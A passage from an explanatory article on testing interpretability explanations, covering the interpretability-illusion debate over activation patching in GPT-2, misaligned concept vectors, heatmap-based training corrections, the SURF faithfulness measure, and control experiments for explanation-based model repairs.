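| Layer 8 neurons | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Most of the neuron direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part that cannot influence the layer's output. That part had supplied the difference between the sentences, as the first value did in the tiny network. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Training can find many misleading directions among the neurons because the layer maps 3,072 neurons to 768 outputs, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions that don't affect the output.

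Makelov and colleagues also show that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to an edit like ROME's. An edit could therefore work by switching on an inactive pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain Hase and colleagues' result.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that a network's activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a real representation can lie partly in those directions. They also argue that the test would reject the third value in the tiny network, which everyone agrees determines the output. After they removed the ignored part of that direction, the patch changed the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of to 5.

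This calculation depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling the shortened direction, although the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. They expected rescaling to strengthen their case, but after rescaling, the patch adds $(0, 1.6, 0.8)$ and the output is $2 \times 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$, so the third value passes. The misleading direction passes too, because the output of this network depends on the hidden values along only one direction. The tiny network illustrates the problem well, but the test can't separate good directions from misleading ones in it.

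Their other objections are stronger. The neuron patch flipped only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. A typical sentence starts with log-odds of 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. Reducing the log-odds by 46.7% still leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component that shifts the log-odds by half matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

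Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way might only produce one memorised answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

The two groups disagree about terminology, but both think a change in output is not enough evidence on its own. The experiment on names supports this. Patching all the layer 8 neurons had almost no effect, so a patch along one direction among them could change the output without showing how the model normally chooses a name.

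### A vector with the wrong name

A CAV can also work for reasons that have little to do with its label. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, deliberately built vectors for the wrong thing and tested how well they detected the right one. For "horse", the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary CAV on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on other images without horses and collect 50 that it mistakes for images of horses.
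3. Train a second CAV to separate these mistakes from ordinary images without horses.

The second vector was trained without any images of horses. Yet over 148 object concepts in ResNet50, an image classifier, such misaligned vectors detected the original concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the misaligned vectors kept 24 of the 31 points above chance. The two kinds had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet".

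Part of this overlap comes from scenery. The ordinary vector for "car", for example, also responded to roads and vegetation. But some of the images mistaken for a concept may have resembled the concept itself. A cow could be mistaken for a horse because of its legs and tail, but a vector that detects legs and tails still detects features of horses. The overlap therefore probably overstates how much ordinary CAVs depend on irrelevant cues.

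Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures of how well a vector matches its concept. *Hard accuracy* is its accuracy after someone replaces the background of each test image with an unrelated one. The *segmentation score* is the share of the evidence for the concept that comes from the object itself. If $\phi^+(q)$ is the positive evidence at position $q$ and $M$ is the region the object covers, the score for one image is

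$$\frac{\sum_{q \in M} \phi^+(q)}{\sum_{q} \phi^+(q)}$$

*Augmentation robustness* tests whether changes that should not affect the concept, such as flipping the image, leave the vector's reading alone. If such a change moves the activation by $\Delta z$ and $v$ has length 1, robustness is the average of

$$1 - \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z|}{\|\Delta z\|}$$

For $\Delta z = (3, 4)$, the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ scores 0 and the perpendicular vector $(0.8, -0.6)$ scores 1. High scores on this measure are easy to get because nearly all directions in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular to $\Delta z$. In 10,000 dimensions, a random vector would average about 0.992, which is higher than the 0.978 that ordinary CAVs got when noise was added to the images.

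Hard accuracy is more informative. When the backgrounds changed, the accuracy of ordinary CAVs fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, and that of pattern-CAVs fell from 80.4% to 53.5%. The best vectors, trained on outlines of the objects, reached 60.7%. The vectors still had some meaning, since moving activations towards "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time and those of most other classes only about 50% of the time.

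Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that pattern-CAVs may suit model correction because they capture everything that goes with the concept. If so, the extra content that makes a vector a worse description of the concept could make it better for repairing the model. They did not test this, and the damage that entangled CAVs did to valid evidence in skin lesion classifiers is a reason for caution.

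### Better behaviour without better explanations

If repairs work because the explanations are true, the training methods that most improve a model's behaviour should also tend to produce the best explanations. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* tested this with heatmaps instead of concepts. The researchers pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three confounders: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background associated with the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. Every training method received the same masks showing where the clothing was, but used them differently.

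Two methods used the masks to change the training data. *Sufficiency* trained the network on the clothing alone, and *Uncertainty* discouraged confident answers when the clothing was missing. The other two constrained the network's heatmaps. *Invariance* penalised importance outside the clothing, and *Alignment* trained the heatmap to match the mask.

When the confounder was assigned at random in the test images, changing the data raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points, while constraining the heatmaps raised it by at most 1.6. Constraining the heatmaps improved plausibility more, measured as the share of the heatmap's importance that fell on the clothing. It raised this share by up to 14 points on average, while *Sufficiency*, the method that most improved behaviour, raised it by less.

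To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers also tested them on images that contained only the clothing or only the confounder. They subtracted the second accuracy from the first:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{clothing}} - A_{\text{confounder}}$$

A network with 70% accuracy on clothing alone and 40% on the confounder alone has $\Phi = 30$ points. *Sufficiency* gave the most reliable improvements here too, especially for patches and backgrounds that were strongly correlated with the class. It helped less with colour casts, because a cast also covers the clothing and so remains when the clothing is isolated from the rest of the image.

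The researchers also measured faithfulness by altering the pixels that a heatmap rated most important and checking whether the network's answer changed sooner than when they altered less important ones. With a strong background confounder, *Sufficiency* improved accuracy and reliance on clothing, but faithfulness fell for all six heatmap methods. Conversely, heatmaps of an uncorrected network could be highly faithful because they correctly highlighted the patch it relied on.

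The reported accuracy gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each method's strength using the same test images on which they report accuracy. Comparing the two uses of the masks is still informative, because if they had tested only a method that constrains heatmaps, they might have credited the explanations for an improvement that the masks could have produced without them.

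### Comparing an explanation with the model's outputs

A more direct test of faithfulness is to calculate the model's output from the explanation alone. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, do this for methods that discover concepts automatically. Such an explanation gives a reading $c_{ik}$ for each concept $k$ of class $i$ in an image, and an importance $\alpha_{ik}$. Their measure, SURF, multiplies the two and adds up the results:

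$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, c_{ik}$$

If two concepts have readings of 2 and 0.5 and importances of 3 and 2, multiplying each reading by its importance and adding the results gives an implied class score of $6 + 1 = 7$. If the model's score is 10, the error is 3. Kumar and Ahuja call this simple formula a *surrogate* and use it to represent the sum a reader would do mentally. Earlier surrogates were more complicated, so they could reproduce a model's answer from an explanation even when no reader could.

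SURF reports the average error in the scores over all classes, and a second error for the probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation implies 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2. The largest possible error is 1.

Kumar and Ahuja checked SURF against two earlier measures by making an explanation progressively worse. They started with a perfect explanation, taken from the weights of the network's last layer, then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well. The table gives the probability error under each measure.

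| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure ignores importances, so it did not detect the first change. ConceptSHAP's measure trains an extra network to rebuild the model's activations, and it gave the completely random explanation its best score. The check suits SURF because a last layer computes a weighted sum of readings, but any measure of faithfulness should pass it.

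They then applied SURF to seven methods, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that classified photographs of objects.

| Method | Probability error | Same top answer as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

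Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Explanations from four of them almost always implied the model's top answer but got the probabilities wrong, by 0.628 in ICE's case. These four would score almost the same on simulatability, the share of the model's answers that someone can predict from an explanation.

Some of the errors may come from how SURF uses the importances. CRAFT computes them with a sensitivity analysis, and ConceptSHAP with Shapley values, which divide credit among concepts. Neither method presents these numbers as weights in a sum, so an explanation could rank concepts correctly and still get a poor score. SURF also works only on a network's last layer, while most of the corrections and steering methods described earlier act on layers before it.

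An explanation with a low SURF error can still give its concepts the wrong names, because the calculation doesn't use the names. A repair based on an explanation with a high error may still work. For example, a single accurate watermark vector may be enough to stop a classifier from relying on watermarks, even if the rest of the explanation misses most of what determines the "horse" score.

### When a correct explanation fails

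A failed intervention is also weak evidence against an explanation if a correct explanation would often have failed the same test. This can happen when the intervention is poor. Kumar and Ahuja object to tests that delete a concept by setting it to zero, since zero may not mean that the concept is absent, and the deletion can alter other concepts. The changed activation may also be unlike any the network normally produces, and the network's response to it is then little evidence of how it treats ordinary activations.

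A steering vector can also fail because it is applied at the wrong strength. Someone who tried it only at strengths that were too low or too high would wrongly conclude that it had nothing to do with the concept.

Networks may also spread a concept over many directions. Suppose a watermark adds 3 points to the "horse" score along each of four directions, and the classifier answers "horse" whenever the score is above 5. Removing one direction lowers the watermark's contribution from 12 to 9, so the answer stays the same, even though the explanation that identified this direction was correct. Measuring the score as well as the answer would reveal the effect.

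Wu and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. Earlier research had identified two attention heads in layer 8 as carrying the signal about name order. When Wu and colleagues patched a trained direction in any single head, the model never gave the answer they predicted. Patching the two heads together worked in fewer than 20% of cases, although leaving out either one hurt more than leaving out any other head. These two heads matter most, but testing one head at a time would have suggested that neither mattered.

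Some networks also have backup components. Suppose a score is the larger of two values, and both are 5. Setting either value to zero leaves the score at 5, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence of this in language models, where a normally inactive component can take over when another is removed.

### Controls for the inference

Controls can show how often a false explanation would have succeeded. Suppose someone removes a watermark vector from a classifier's activations and gets these invented results:

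| Intervention | Worst group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Random directions, same size of change | 21% on average |
| Vector for a matched wrong concept | 60% |
| Watermark vector | 80% |
| Last layer retrained with the same labels | 78% |

**Random directions of equal size** test whether any disturbance would have helped. Each random edit should change the activation by the same length as the real repair, because projecting out a random direction usually changes very little. A vector no better than random has a 1 in 100 chance of beating 99 random directions. This control is easy to pass. The misleading direction in GPT-2 would probably beat random ones, because the researchers had trained it to change the output. For a claim about location, the equivalent control is to repeat the edit at other layers, and ROME's success at nearly all of them shows why this is necessary.

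**A matched wrong concept** is harder to beat. One can be built with the procedure for misaligned CAVs, by collecting images without a watermark that the watermark detector misclassifies and training a vector on them with the same method and number of examples as for the watermark vector. In the table, this vector achieves 40 of the 60 points gained, so only the other 20 are evidence that the watermark itself was the problem.

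To test what the explanation added, we can retrain the last layer on the same labels without it. This does nearly as well here, so the vector was hardly needed, although the concept name given to it could still be correct. For corrections that include fine-tuning, such as RR-ClArC, it is also useful to run the same fine-tuning with a random vector in the penalty. Any improvement that remains comes from the additional training.

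**Held-out concepts and examples** help show whether a method works beyond the cases used to develop it. Researchers can choose the layer, strength and type of vector using some confounders, then apply the same choices to new ones. For a single concept, such as a watermark, they can estimate the vector from one style and test it on another.

**Side effects** matter because a true explanation also implies what should stay the same. When Hase and colleagues edited a fact about one subject, they checked similar subjects too. An edit that moves Paris to another country should not move Marseille. If $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the new answer for Marseille before and after the edit, their score is

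$$1 - \frac{|p' - p|}{0.5 + |p - 0.5|}$$

A rise from 0.01 to 0.03 gives $1 - 0.02/0.99 \approx 0.98$, nearly perfect. A rise to 0.90 gives 0.10, which suggests that the edit changed much more than the intended fact. A correct explanation can also have side effects if the network entangles two concepts, so the absence of side effects is stronger evidence for an explanation than their presence is against it.

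Even a repair that passes all five controls might work through a pathway that is normally inactive. To rule this out, researchers must also check that the direction's reading varies on ordinary inputs and that this variation affects the output. If the confounder was planted, they can add it to an image and trace the change through the later layers. If it occurs naturally, they can remove the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers and check whether the repair's effect remains, as Makelov and colleagues did.

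### When a working repair is enough

An engineer could reasonably object that an explanation's accuracy doesn't matter if the intervention works. If a skin lesion classifier no longer relies on timestamps and its accuracy on other images hasn't fallen, patients benefit whether or not the vector was accurate. ROME changed facts reliably even though tracing did not predict where its edits would work. Requiring a correct account of the mechanism first would have delayed a useful method.

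This argument is sound as long as the tests cover the conditions in which people will use the model. Otherwise, the engineer has to predict how the repair will behave in new conditions, and that depends on why it worked. A repair that removed the scenery typical of watermarked photographs instead of the watermark itself could fail when the watermark appears on a different kind of photograph. Makelov and colleagues cite studies in which editing one fact in a model often failed to change other facts that follow from it. For instance, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model might still direct visitors to the Paris metro.

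The engineer can often skip the tests with random directions and the wrong concept, since these mainly check whether the explanation is true. The engineer still needs to compare the repair with simpler methods and check for side effects, because the results determine whether the repair is worth using.
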